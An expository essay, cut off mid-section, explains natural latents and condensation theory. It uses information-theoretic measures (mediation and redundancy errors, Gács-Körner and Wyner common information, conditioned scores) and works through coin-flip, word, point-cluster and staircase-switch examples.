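A latent variable Λ satisfies *redundancy* if each observable alone determines it, meaning H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The green lines are a natural latent because both pictures contain all of them and have nothing else in common.

Few latents outside toy examples meet both conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far a latent falls short:

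mediation error = H(X₁ | Λ) + … + H(Xₙ | Λ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ)

redundancy error = the largest of H(Λ | X₁), …, H(Λ | Xₙ).

The mediation error is the average number of extra bits that a code needs if it treats the observables as independent given Λ. With two observables it equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the mutual information that remains once the latent is known. A latent is natural to within ε if neither error exceeds ε.

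Here are both errors, in bits, for the five latents that an agent could add to the three-word example.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| a constant | 2 | 0 |
| the topic | 0 | 0 |
| a copy of the first word | 0 | 1 |
| the topic together with an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 1 |
| a copy of all three words | 0 | 2 |

Mediation rules out the constant because it contains too little information, and redundancy rules out latents that contain private detail. For example, a copy of the first word fails redundancy because the second word leaves one bit of it unknown. Only the topic passes both tests. An agent could relabel the topic's values, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two exact natural latents over the same observables determine each other, which is also why agents can translate between such latents.

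In earlier work, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that the remaining observables determine the latent when any one is left out. This form suits a latent that can be determined from many observables together but not from any single one.

### From single flips to batches

The bias of a coin is such a latent. It satisfies mediation exactly, since the flips are independent given the bias, so whether it is natural depends on redundancy. For the coin whose bias is 0.2 or 0.8, one flip leaves 0.72 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so single flips fall far short of the strong form of redundancy. Three flips leave 0.41 bits.

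Each observable could instead be a batch of flips. For this case, the table compares the information two batches share with the uncertainty about the bias that remains after seeing one of them.

| Flips in each batch | Bits the two batches share | Bits left in the bias after one batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

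A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the value in the middle column. With single flips, the constant is natural to within 0.10 bits, while the bias is natural only to within 0.72 bits. With batches of ten flips, the constant leaves 0.88 bits of dependence unexplained, while the bias has an error of only 0.07 bits. A small error therefore means little unless the observables share much more information than the size of the error.

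Wentworth and Lorell argue that three single flips of a coin with an unknown bias have no natural latent. A latent recoverable from the first flip alone contains at most one bit, so it must be either close to a constant or roughly equivalent to that flip. But the other two flips don't reveal the first, and they remain dependent even when the first is known.

The share of heads among all the flips is not a good substitute for the bias because it fails both conditions. Given the number of heads in all twenty flips, the count in one batch of ten fixes the count in the other, so the batches are strongly dependent. Neither batch alone reveals the total. Wentworth and Lorell use the same problem with a die to warn that the small uncertainty left in a natural latent matters. Replacing the bias with an exact statistic of the data adds digits that depend on details the batches don't share.

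Flips can also satisfy the weak form of redundancy without being grouped into batches. With eleven flips, any ten leave about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell still prefer batches in applications, because the error bounds they proved grow with the number of observables, and two long batches count as only two observables.

Batches also help with the concept of a dog. A single dog may have three legs, so you can't learn the general properties of dogs from just one. Two random samples of a thousand dogs each give nearly the same picture of those general properties, and the samples are roughly independent given those properties. On this account, the natural latent is the set of statistical facts about dogs in general, including facts about their genome that most people who have the concept don't know. Wentworth and Lorell admit that limited memory doesn't explain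 why people organise their thinking around a latent whose value they mostly don't know, and they leave the question open.

Which latent variables are natural depends on which parts of the world one compares. Distant regions of the gas in a piston near equilibrium share a temperature, a pressure and a density. If two pistons of equal radius push against each other, their gases settle at the same pressure but may keep different temperatures and densities, so only the pressure is natural across the two pistons.

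### Two older measures of shared information

Information theorists had already studied each condition separately. Gács and Körner in 1973 and Wyner in 1975 proposed different measures of what two variables have in common, which *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) defines as follows:

K(X₁; X₂) = the maximum of H(f(X₁)), over functions f and g for which f(X₁) = g(X₂) with probability 1

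C(X₁; X₂) = the minimum of I(W; X₁, X₂), over variables W that make X₁ and X₂ independent.

Gács and Körner's K is the entropy of the largest latent that satisfies redundancy. Wyner's C is the least information a latent can carry about the pair while satisfying mediation.

*Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) describes a simple way to find K for variables with finitely many values. The values of X₁ are listed on the left and those of X₂ on the right, and a line joins two values whenever they can occur together. If two people each see one variable and must always give the same answer, their answer must be the same for both ends of a line, so the most they can report is which connected piece of the diagram contains their values. For the first two words, cat and dog form one piece and hammer and saw form another, so the piece is the topic and K is 1 bit.

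For finite variables, mutual information always lies between the two measures:

K(X₁; X₂) ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ C(X₁; X₂).

The left inequality holds because processing X₁ and X₂ separately can't increase the information they share, so if both functions yield the same variable, that variable's entropy is at most I(X₁; X₂). The right inequality holds because, if X₁ and X₂ are independent given W, anything X₁ reveals about X₂ must also be in W.

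The three quantities are equal exactly when the common part explains all the dependence. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) gives Wyner's version of this condition, in which one can write X₁ as (X₁′, V) and X₂ as (X₂′, V), with X₁′ and X₂′ independent given V. V is then an exact natural latent. The two pictures have this form, with the green lines as V and the purple lines as X₁′ and X₂′. For the first two words, V is the topic, and all three quantities equal 1 bit.

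A variable and a slightly noisy copy of it have no exact natural latent. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip, and let X₂ be the same result, reversed with probability 0.1. Every combination of values can occur, so the diagram is connected and K is zero. The mutual information is 0.531 bits, and *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives C as 0.873 bits. Wyner's best latent is a hidden fair bit W, and each variable is a copy of W reversed independently with probability about 0.053. Explaining the dependence therefore takes more bits than the variables share.

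Two flips of the coin whose bias is 0.2 or 0.8 work in the same way with more noise. The bias plays the part of W, and each flip has a 0.2 probability of landing on the side that the bias doesn't favour. Here K is zero, I is 0.10 bits and C is 0.46 bits. Wyner's measure also separates two models that the predictive distribution could not, since the latent in the rival model, where the coin sometimes has two heads, carries 0.57 bits about the two flips. An agent that minimises this quantity would therefore choose the model with biases 0.2 and 0.8. This criterion selects a latent for the current observables but doesn't guarantee that it will suit new ones. If the rival were the true mechanism, the agent's model would give the wrong probabilities for a third flip.

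Even a little noise destroys an exact natural latent. Suppose each word in the three-word example has a 1 per cent chance of being a misprint, which is equally likely to be any of the four words. Every string is then possible, so K falls from 1 bit to zero and no exact natural latent exists. The words are still independent given the topic, and one word leaves only about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the topic. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states that, in general, C changes continuously with the distribution while K can jump. A theory of concepts based on exact redundancy would therefore apply to almost nothing that people observe, which is why Wentworth and Lorell need approximate natural latents.

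The measures also behave differently when one adds observables. *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) generalises C to any number of variables. Adding a variable can never lower C, because a latent that explains the larger set also explains the smaller one. This is odd for a measure of what things have in common. Adding a variable can never raise K, because the same answer must then be computable from each of a larger set of observables. In the three-word example, both remain at 1 bit however many words one adds from the same topic.

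### Latents that contain noise

In the misprint example, the topic is no longer a function of the words, because even all three together leave a slight chance that the topic is the other one. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) considers Wyner's measure when the latent W must be a function of the observed pair. For the noisy copy, this restriction raises the minimum from 0.873 bits to 1, which is reached when W is a copy of one of the two variables.

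Wentworth and Lorell originally used a definition of redundancy that allows the latent to contain noise. It requires that once one knows either observable, the other gives no further information about the latent. For two observables, the errors of a *stochastic natural latent* are

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂),

while those of a *deterministic natural latent* are

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂).

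A deterministic natural latent is always a stochastic one too, with errors at least as small, because the information that X₂ adds about Λ can't exceed the uncertainty left after observing X₁. But a stochastic natural latent need not be deterministic. For example, the topic together with an unrelated coin flip is an exact stochastic natural latent, since the words carry no information about the flip, but its deterministic redundancy error is 1 bit. The stochastic conditions therefore let an agent add any amount of irrelevant noise to a concept.

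A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives the example of temperature, which affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. Neither sign is enough to determine the exact temperature, but if both change at about the same temperature, an observer who has seen one learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the other. The temperature is then an approximate stochastic natural latent, and whether it is above or below that point is an approximate deterministic one.

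If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, then an exact deterministic one also exists. This is because the joint distribution must consist of separate blocks, as it does for animals and tools, and the label of the block is an exact deterministic natural latent.

The approximate case is harder. For example, suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and Alice and Bob each flip the coin many times. The bias explains all the dependence between their runs. But *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* shows that Bob's run always adds about half a bit to what Alice knows about the bias, however long the runs are. His flips double her sample, which halves the variance of her estimate, and this amounts to half a bit of information. Longer runs reveal more digits of the bias, but the last of these digits are always uncertain.

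The post derives this kind of limit from an identity that holds for any latent and any pair of observables:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

If the latent explains all the dependence, the last term is zero. The two redundancy errors then add up to the information the latent carries about the observables beyond what they share, and the smallest possible total is C − I. For two variables with a joint normal distribution and correlation ρ, that total is log₂(1 + ρ). It approaches 1 bit, or half a bit per observable, as ρ approaches 1, but is zero when the variables are identical. Leaving some dependence unexplained reduces the error, but for highly correlated normal variables the best compromise still leaves about a fifth of a bit.

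Half a bit matters less as the runs get longer, because the information they share grows without limit. Two runs of a thousand flips already share about 3.9 bits. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) suggests that an agent can also round the bias by keeping only its first binary digit, which shows whether the coin favours heads. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that after one run of a thousand flips, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about which side will be more common in the next run. That uncertainty comes almost entirely from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. But using the more common side in the first run as the latent leaves roughly 2.9 of the 3.9 shared bits unexplained. Finer rounding explains more but makes the two runs more likely to disagree about the rounded value.

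### Removing the noise in general

Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof that such rounding always works, and in August 2025 they announced one. Their theorem stated that if a stochastic natural latent exists with errors of at most ε, a deterministic one exists with errors of at most about 9ε. The proof first replaced the latent with a fresh sample of it drawn from one observable. It then took a Pareto-optimal latent, meaning one where no error could fall without another rising, and merged the values that implied the same predictions.

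The proof was wrong because one of its transformations, which should have increased the error by at most a small factor, could increase it without limit. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found the flaw after about twenty hours of working through the proof. Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper doesn't depend on the theorem, because it uses deterministic latents from the start. They explain that an earlier version with stochastic latents needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout.

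Harwood and Gillen still thought the claim was true. They searched numerically for pairs of variables where the best deterministic latent did much worse than the best stochastic one, comparing the sums of the three errors. The worst ratio they found was about 1.82, for two-valued variables, and they found nothing worse that held up for three-valued ones. They also noted that every pair has some simple deterministic latents. A constant has a total error of I(X₁; X₂), and a copy of one variable has a total error equal to its conditional entropy given the other. These latents don't prove the claim, because they can all be far from the best. If two strings share their first k bits and each then has k independent bits, these latents all have total errors of k bits, although the shared bits form an exact natural latent.

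In August 2026, Lorell, in *Redux*, published a new proof. It shows that there is a constant c such that, for any two variables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the two variables satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ c × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)].

Lorell proved this with c = 1771, far above the factor of 9 in the failed proof. Language models helped him obtain the proof and wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The result seems secure, since a reader connected the proof to his own formal version of the conjecture, written independently before the post appeared, and checked it again. But Lorell gives no version in ordinary prose, and he says a constructive proof is still wanted. Contributors to the discussion have since reduced c to 96, and one reports a proof that it can't be lower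 than 1.948.

For the two-bias coin with two batches of ten flips, the bias has stochastic errors totaling about 0.12 bits. Multiplying by the theorem's constant of 96 gives a guarantee of about 11 bits, which is useless because a constant latent already achieves 0.88 bits. The guarantee improves on the constant latent only when the stochastic errors total about 0.01 bits or less, which takes batches of more than twenty flips. If the true constant is close to 2, as the numerical searches suggest, the guarantee for batches of ten would be about 0.24 bits. The bias itself does better, with deterministic errors totaling 0.13 bits.

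The theorem adds the errors together, and this matters because the two errors can't always be bounded separately. A deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the stochastic one may have a redundancy error that exceeds any fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. In the discussion of Lorell's post, a reader shared a counterexample by the language model Claude Opus 5. It uses the noisy copy, with a latent that shows X₁ with some small probability and is otherwise blank. This latent explains slightly more of the dependence than a constant does, and its redundancy error is very small. A deterministic latent that explains at least as much can't be constant, and every non-constant function of the two variables has a redundancy error of at least H(X₁ | X₂), about 0.47 bits here. As the probability of showing X₁ shrinks, the ratio of the deterministic latent's redundancy error to the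 stochastic one's grows without limit.

Another contributor has extended the theorem to any number of observables, with machine-checked proofs for strong redundancy, weak redundancy, and the cases in between. The bounds in these versions depend on that number.

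## Organising many latent variables by what they are about

A natural latent captures what every observable in a set has in common, but observables often share different things with different others. Suppose the first of the three words is on one page and the other two are on another. Both pages have the same topic, but a separate fair coin flip for each page decides whether it is in English or French. A reader can tell the language from any word. The second and third words then share a topic and a language, while the first shares only the topic with them.

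No exact natural latent exists over these three words. The topic alone fails mediation, because it leaves one bit of dependence between the second and third words. Adding the second page's language satisfies mediation, but redundancy then fails because the first word gives no information about that language. An agent would do better with two concepts, provided it also tracks which words each one is about.

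Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with systems of latents like this one. *Research directions in condensation* describes its subject as how descriptions of the world are organised into conceptual parts, and illustrates this with a visual scene. One latent might give the rough position and orientation of a tree, and so be relevant to many points of the image, while another might describe a single branch and be relevant to only a few.

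### A latent for every set of observables

A latent variable model in this theory has one latent, Y(B), for every non-empty set B of observables. B is the latent's *scope* (Eisenstat calls it the "contribution set"). There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible scopes for n observables, so three words have seven. Most of the latents are normally constants, which is equivalent to leaving them out. In the example with two pages, the topic has the scope {1, 2, 3} and the second page's language has the scope {2, 3}.

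Condensation distinguishes latents only by scope. If all three words stood on a single page, topic and language would both have the scope {1, 2, 3}, so they would count as one latent with four values, and the theory gives no reason to divide it further. Condensation can therefore separate concepts that are about different observables, but not "animal" from "French" when both the topic and the language bear on every word.

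The agent may put any information it likes into any latent, subject to one rule. It must be able to rebuild each observable from the latents that have this observable in their scope:

H(Xᵢ | all Y(B) with i in B) = 0 for every i.

The topic alone breaks the rule, because it doesn't determine whether an animal word is "cat" or "dog". So the agent also needs latents whose scope is a single word, each holding one bit in the original three-word example. In *Condensation*, Demski calls these "bottom" latents and calls a latent that covers every observable the "top" latent. He adds that anything in the top latent must be uncertain. A coin's bias can go there only if the agent doesn't know it, since a known bias has no entropy and is background knowledge.

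Demski explains scope with the analogy of an information desk. Visitors bring questions from a known list and may ask several at once. The clerks remember none of the answers and rely on notebooks, each tagged with one or more of the questions. A clerk waits until a visitor has asked everything, then fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. Clerks can follow written instructions perfectly, however complicated, so the only thing to minimise is the total amount of text they fetch.

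Giving a notebook more than one tag can keep the clerk from fetching the same material twice. Demski imagines a notebook on fluid mechanics and another on population dynamics, both of which rely on differential equations. If each contained its own explanation of differential equations, the clerk would fetch that explanation twice for a visitor with questions about both subjects. Putting the explanation in a third notebook, with the tags of both, avoids the duplication. This helps only with visitors who ask about both subjects, so the theory depends on several questions arriving together.

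In this picture, the questions are the observables, the notebooks are the latents and the tags are the scopes. *Condensation and Relevance* describes the assignment of scopes as similar to a library's card catalogue, which tells a reader which books to fetch for a given purpose. The picture comes from a version of the theory for strings of text. The version for random variables replaces the length of a notebook with an entropy.

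### What a question costs

Let A be the set of observables that someone asks about. The clerk fetches every latent whose scope has at least one member in common with A. The *simple score* of A adds up their entropies:

simple score of A = Σ H(Y(B)), over every B that overlaps A.

This charges for each notebook as if a clerk had to make sense of it alone. But whenever the clerk fetches a notebook, every notebook with all of its tags and more comes along too. The writer can therefore assume that the reader has those at hand, as a text on fluid mechanics assumes a knowledge of differential equations. Writing Y(>B) for all the latents whose scope strictly contains B, the *conditioned score* is

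conditioned score of A = Σ H(Y(B) | Y(>B)), over every B that overlaps A.

Suppose an agent files the topic at {1, 2, 3} and files each complete word, including its topic, at that word alone. The simple score for words 1 and 2 is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 bits. Given the topic, each word has only one bit of information left, so the conditioned score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits.

Neither score can be lower than the joint entropy of the observables in A. To see why, list the latents that the clerk fetches so that larger scopes come before smaller ones. Their joint entropy is the sum of each latent's entropy given everything earlier in the list. The earlier latents include all those of strictly larger scope, because a set that contains B overlaps A whenever B does. Conditioning on more variables can't raise an entropy, so each term in this sum is at most the corresponding term in the conditioned score. The fetched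 latents also determine the observables in A, by the rebuilding rule, and so have at least as much joint entropy. Hence

H(observables in A) ≤ conditioned score of A ≤ simple score of A.

The table gives the conditioned score, in bits, of several ways to file the original three-word example. The scrambled code is the earlier one with the digits t ⊕ u, u ⊕ v, v ⊕ w and u ⊕ v ⊕ w. The agent files each digit at every word it can't rebuild without that digit, so it files the first, third and fourth digits at word 1 and all four at each of the other two words.

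| Filing | Word 1 | Word 2 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| each word on its own | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| topic at all three words | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| topic at words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| scrambled code | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *joint entropy* | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

When the words are filed separately, answering a question about words 1 and 2 takes 4 bits instead of 3, because both notebooks contain the topic. Filing the topic once, under all three words together, removes the duplication. Every question then takes exactly as many bits as the joint entropy of the words it asks about.

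In the third row, the agent has the right concept but gives it the wrong scope. Since the topic's notebook lacks the tag for word 1, word 1's notebook has to contain the topic as well. Answering a question about words 2 and 3 still requires as little reading as possible, but answering one that combines word 1 with either of the others requires reading the topic twice.

The scrambled code is perfect for a question about all three words, which is the only case that matters for compression. It does badly on smaller questions: to find word 2 alone, the clerk has to fetch the entire code. The conditioned score therefore distinguishes two codes that description length could not.

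### Thirty-six points

A larger example shows what scores well when latents have several levels. Suppose an agent observes the positions of 36 points in a plane. The points form four clusters of nine, and the clusters form two groups of two. Clusters in the same group lie near each other, and all four have the same shape. The agent knows in advance which points belong together, but not where they will be or what shape the clusters will have.

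To make the entropies easy to calculate, let the plane be a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, each with 16 boxes of 16 cells. Each group falls in a random region, and each of its clusters falls in a random box of that region. Each point lands in one of four cells in its cluster's box. The shape determines whether those cells form one diagonal, the other diagonal, or the central square. The choices are all independent, and the options for each are equally likely.

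A hierarchical model has a latent for each of these choices. The shape takes 1.58 bits and covers all 36 points. Each group's region takes 6 bits and covers 18 points, each cluster's box takes 4 bits and covers nine, and each point's cell takes 2 bits and covers only that point. The whole picture takes 1.58 + 12 + 16 + 72 = 101.58 bits.

Other models can generate the same distribution. A sequential model predicts each point from all the points before it. Whatever is new in the fifth point can affect every later one, so the corresponding latent has points 5 to 36 in its scope. A third kind of model, like many neural networks that generate images, converts a single vector of random numbers into the whole picture, so that vector has every point in its scope. The table compares the models' conditioned scores with the joint entropy, in bits, when the points arrive cluster by cluster.

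| Model | First point | Last point | Last cluster | All 36 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each point on its own | 12.9 | 12.9 | 116.3 | 465.1 |
| sequential | 12.9 | 101.6 | 101.6 | 101.6 |
| single noise vector | 101.6 | 101.6 | 101.6 | 101.6 |
| hierarchical | 13.6 | 13.6 | 29.6 | 101.6 |
| *joint entropy* | 12.9 | 12.9 | 29.6 | 101.6 |

The sequential model is optimal for questions about the first point, the first two, and so on up to all 36. But a question about the last point alone requires as many latents as one about the whole picture, because every earlier latent can affect that point. The single noise vector is efficient only for questions about the whole picture. The hierarchical model is close to optimal for all these questions, because each latent is connected only to the points it affects.

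It overcounts by 0.67 bits for a single point because one point doesn't always reveal the shape. A point in a corner of its box must belong to a diagonal cluster, and the corner determines which diagonal. A point in the central square, which occurs two-thirds of the time, leaves two equally likely shapes, which is one bit of uncertainty. Nine points from the same cluster leave less than 0.003 bits of uncertainty.

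The agent could avoid these extra bits by leaving the shape out. A question about one point would then take exactly 12.9 bits, but one about all 36 would take 133.1. Even a question about two points from the same cluster takes fewer bits with the shape (15.6) than without it (15.8). The choice of concepts here depends on which questions are common, since an agent that nearly always asked about single points would still do better to leave the shape out.

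### When every question costs the minimum

This dependence disappears if one model gives the lowest possible cost for every question at once. A *perfect condensation* is a latent variable model whose conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every set of observables. Besides the rebuilding rule, it has to meet two conditions, which together are also sufficient:

- Each latent is a function of any single observable in its scope, so H(Y(B) | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i in B.
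- Given the latents of strictly larger scope, each latent is independent of all the others, except those whose scope lies inside its own.

The conditions follow from splitting the excess bits for a question into two nonnegative parts. The first is the conditioned score minus the joint entropy of the latents that the clerk fetches, which measures dependence between latents that the hierarchy of scopes doesn't account for. The second is the entropy that remains in those latents once the agent knows the observables it asked about, which measures irrelevant text. An agent uses one excess bit of the first kind when it files each word separately and asks about two, and one of the second kind when it uses the scrambled code and asks about word 1.

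To test whether a model is perfect, it is enough to check the questions about single observables and the question about all of them. If the questions about single observables involve no irrelevant text, each observable determines every latent whose scope includes it, so questions about several observables involve no irrelevant text either. If the full set of observables shows no unexplained dependence between latents, no smaller set can, because the first part for a smaller set is a sum of some of the same non-negative terms. For the 36 points, this reduces the number of checks from 68,719,476,735 to 37.

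The two-page example has a perfect condensation, even though no exact natural latent covers the three words. Answering a question about word 2 requires its topic, its page's language and its own private bit, which total 3 bits, the same as the word's entropy. Answering a question about all three words requires 6 bits, one for each of the six independent choices behind them.

For a single shared concept, the two theories closely agree. Suppose an agent files a latent Λ at all the observables and each complete observable at itself. The overcharge for a question about the set A is then

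[Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) − H(X_A | Λ)] + H(Λ | X_A),

where the sum runs over the observables in A and X_A stands for all of them together. The bracket is the mediation error for A. For a question about one observable it vanishes, and the overcharge is H(Λ | Xᵢ), which is that observable's redundancy error. So the arrangement is a perfect condensation exactly when Λ is an exact natural latent.

*Condensation* and *Condensation and Relevance* both use the example of repeated flips of one coin, where the latent that condensation finds is the coin's bias. By the formula, this example works much better when the observables are batches of ten flips than when they are single flips. Suppose the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8. If the agent files the bias, a question about a single flip requires 1.72 bits, compared with 1 bit if it files each flip separately. Filing the bias requires fewer bits only for questions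 about four or more flips. With batches of ten, a question about two batches requires only 0.006 bits more than the minimum if the agent files the bias, compared with 0.88 bits more if it files each batch separately.

Under the conditioned score, the latents in a perfect condensation can depend on one another. The agent that filed the topic at all three words, and each complete word at itself, had a perfect condensation in which every word's latent depended on the topic. Demski's statement that the latents in a perfect condensation are ideally all independent is therefore too strong for this score. Full independence holds in what he calls *simply-perfect condensation*, where even the simple score equals the joint entropy.

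### Two switches and a lamp

Perfect condensation isn't always possible. Suppose a staircase has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and its lamp is lit when the switches are in different positions. Each switch is up or down with equal probability, independently of the other. The lamp's state is the exclusive-or of the two switch positions. Each of the three observables has an entropy of 1 bit. Any two have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and so do all three, because any two determine the third.

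Any two of the three observables are independent. Someone who sees only that the lamp is lit learns nothing about the upper switch, since the lower one could be in either position. In a perfect condensation, a latent with two observables in its scope has to be a function of each of them. A variable that is a function of each of two independent variables is independent of itself, so it must be constant. All the shared notebooks must therefore be empty, which leaves three separate notebooks of one bit each. These are perfect for questions about one or two observables, but a question about all three takes 3 bits instead of 2.

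| Filing | Either switch | Lamp | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three separate notebooks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| one notebook per switch, each also tagged "lamp" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| everything in one notebook | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *joint entropy* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If each switch is also filed under the lamp, the full question takes few bits, but a question about the lamp alone takes one extra bit. The probabilities treat the three observables alike, so the agent could equally well file the lamp and the upper switch and work out the lower one, even though the switches control the lamp. One of these arrangements can score better than another only if some questions are more common than others.

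*Condensation* traces the failure to negative *interaction information*, which for three observables is

H(X₁) + H(X₂) + H(X₃) − H(X₁, X₂) − H(X₁, X₃) − H(X₂, X₃) + H(X₁, X₂, X₃).

Demski leaves out the details, but we can fill them in by counting how often each latent contributes. We replace each entropy in this expression with the conditioned score of the same set. A latent whose scope is one observable then counts once among the single observables, twice among the pairs and once in the full set, which gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. For a scope of two the count is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, and for a scope of three it is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so only the entropy of the top latent remains. In a perfect condensation the scores equal the joint entropies, so the interaction information must equal the entropy of the top latent, which can't be negative. The interaction information of the three words is 6 − 9 + 4 = 1 bit,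 the topic. For the staircase it is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit, so the staircase has no perfect condensation.

The same count gives a minimum error for any filing of the staircase. Since the top latent's entropy is at least zero, the scores of the three single questions and the full question add up to at least as much as the scores of the three pairs, which total at least 6 bits. The joint entropies for those same four questions add up to only 5 bits. In any filing, the four scores therefore exceed the joint entropies by at least one bit in total, and better latents can only change how that bit is divided among the questions.

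Non-negative interaction information doesn't guarantee a perfect condensation either. With two observables, the corresponding quantity is their mutual information, which is positive for a fair bit and its noisy copy. But these have no perfect condensation, because only a constant is a function of each one alone. Eisenstat also works with looser conditions, which he calls almost perfect condensation, and *Research directions in condensation* leaves open how these conditions relate to the scores.

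### Doubts about the notebooks

The example of the three words shows that keeping one notebook per question is not always the best arrangement. Separate notebooks are ideal for visitors who ask about one word, but they use 4 bits for two words when 3 would do. If one visitor in ten asks about two words and the rest ask about one, separate notebooks waste an average of a tenth of a bit per visitor, and the topic filing wastes nothing. In the discussion of *Condensation*, one reader wondered whether separate notebooks were simply the best arrangement, which would make the theory a poor account of latent variables. Another comment asserted that they always count as "perfect". The reply was that the best condensation typically recovers the latents one would want to write down in modelling the problem, and that working through examples is the way to see this.

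The objection becomes stronger if a combination of questions counts as a single question. Demski points out that asking for the capitals of France and Germany could count as one request. Suppose the library has a separate notebook for every combination of the three words. The clerk then fetches one notebook each time, and each retrieval takes as many bits as the joint entropy of what the notebook describes. This library keeps the number of bits retrieved as low as possible, although nothing in it corresponds to the topic.

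Such a library has seven notebooks with 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 4 = 19 bits of text, while the topic filing stores only 4. The scores ignore this difference because they count only retrieval. The rule about tags excludes the seven notebooks, since a question about words 1 and 2 would force the clerk to fetch every notebook that mentions either word. Demski finds this rule artificial. He would prefer a library whose main notebook contained instructions for choosing what else to fetch, but notes that free choice of this kind leads back to one compressed answer per question. He suggests counting storage too. An interesting theory of abstraction might lie between compressing everything together, which would be best if only storage mattered, and compressing each answer separately, which would be best if only retrieval mattered.

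When a perfect condensation exists, its conditioned score for the full set counts every notebook in the library once, so the score equals the total storage. The score is also the joint entropy of all the observables, which is the least storage needed to answer every question. The topic filing therefore minimises both storage and retrieval cost, with no trade-off between them, so the artificial rule matters much less in such cases than it first seems to.

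It matters more for the staircase. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* drops fixed tags in a version of the theory for strings. For each question, it counts only the strings that remain after one deletes as many as possible without losing the answer. Under a similar rule, a clerk with separate notebooks for the two switches and the lamp could leave one behind and work out its contents from the other two. The clerk would then read only as many bits as the joint entropy for every question, although the library would store 3 bits instead of 2. The impossibility of a perfect condensation here is therefore partly a result of the retrieval rule. Without that rule, however, a separate string for every combination of questions becomes attractive again. The post's version does count the bits its main program uses to record the length of each string, which somewhat discourages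 a large collection.

Another objection is that the clerks can carry out any calculation, however long it would take. Suppose a shared notebook should contain two large prime numbers. The writer could replace them with their product, and a clerk could recover both by factoring it. The two versions have the same entropy, so every score is the same, but if the primes are large enough, no existing computer could factor the product in a reasonable time. Demski accepts that this makes condensation a poor model of thinking in this respect, but answers that many other models of rationality also ignore limits on computation.

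The theory can be partly defended because it rewards storing information so that a small part of it is enough to answer a typical question, and reading less text often means less work. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski calls this property *local relevance*. For example, a minus sign shows at a glance that a number is negative, whereas finding gold nuggets in sand requires sifting a lot of it. But the score only limits how much text the clerk has to read, not how hard the text is to decode. It can select a distinction, such as animals versus tools, without selecting a usable way to write that distinction down.

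## When two agents form the same latent variables

Two agents can share a concept even if they record it differently. Alice might record the topic of the three words as "animals" or "tools", while Bob records it as 0 or 1. They share the concept if each agent's latent is a function of the other's, so that knowing one leaves no uncertainty about the other. Both theories give conditions that guarantee this.

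### What the agents must already share

Wentworth and Lorell assume the agents have the same predictive distribution over some observables and agree on how to divide them up. The agents may disagree about anything else, including other observables. Condensation needs the same two assumptions.

If Bob thought each word was equally likely to be any of the four, regardless of the other words, a constant would satisfy mediation for him, and a constant gives no information about the topic. The division into observables also matters because it determines which scopes are available. *Elementary Condensation*, an April 2026 post that uses the three-word example, points out that the observables in a text could be word positions, grammatical phrases or sections of the document, and that each choice gives a different account of what the concepts are about.

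Agents who agree on every probability can also have different concepts because they care about different observables. In the two-page example, all three words share a topic, and the two words on the second page also share a language. If Alice asks about all three words, she has one latent for the topic and another, with a smaller scope, for the second page's language. If Bob asks only about the two words on the second page, topic and language have the same scope for him, so they count as a single latent.

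Comparing latents from two models also requires a single probability space that contains the observables and both sets of latents and leaves each agent's model unchanged. Eisenstat calls this an *amalgamation*. Two models usually have many amalgamations, because neither agent's beliefs determine how its latents relate to the other's. The results below hold in all of them.

### A latent that any other agent can express

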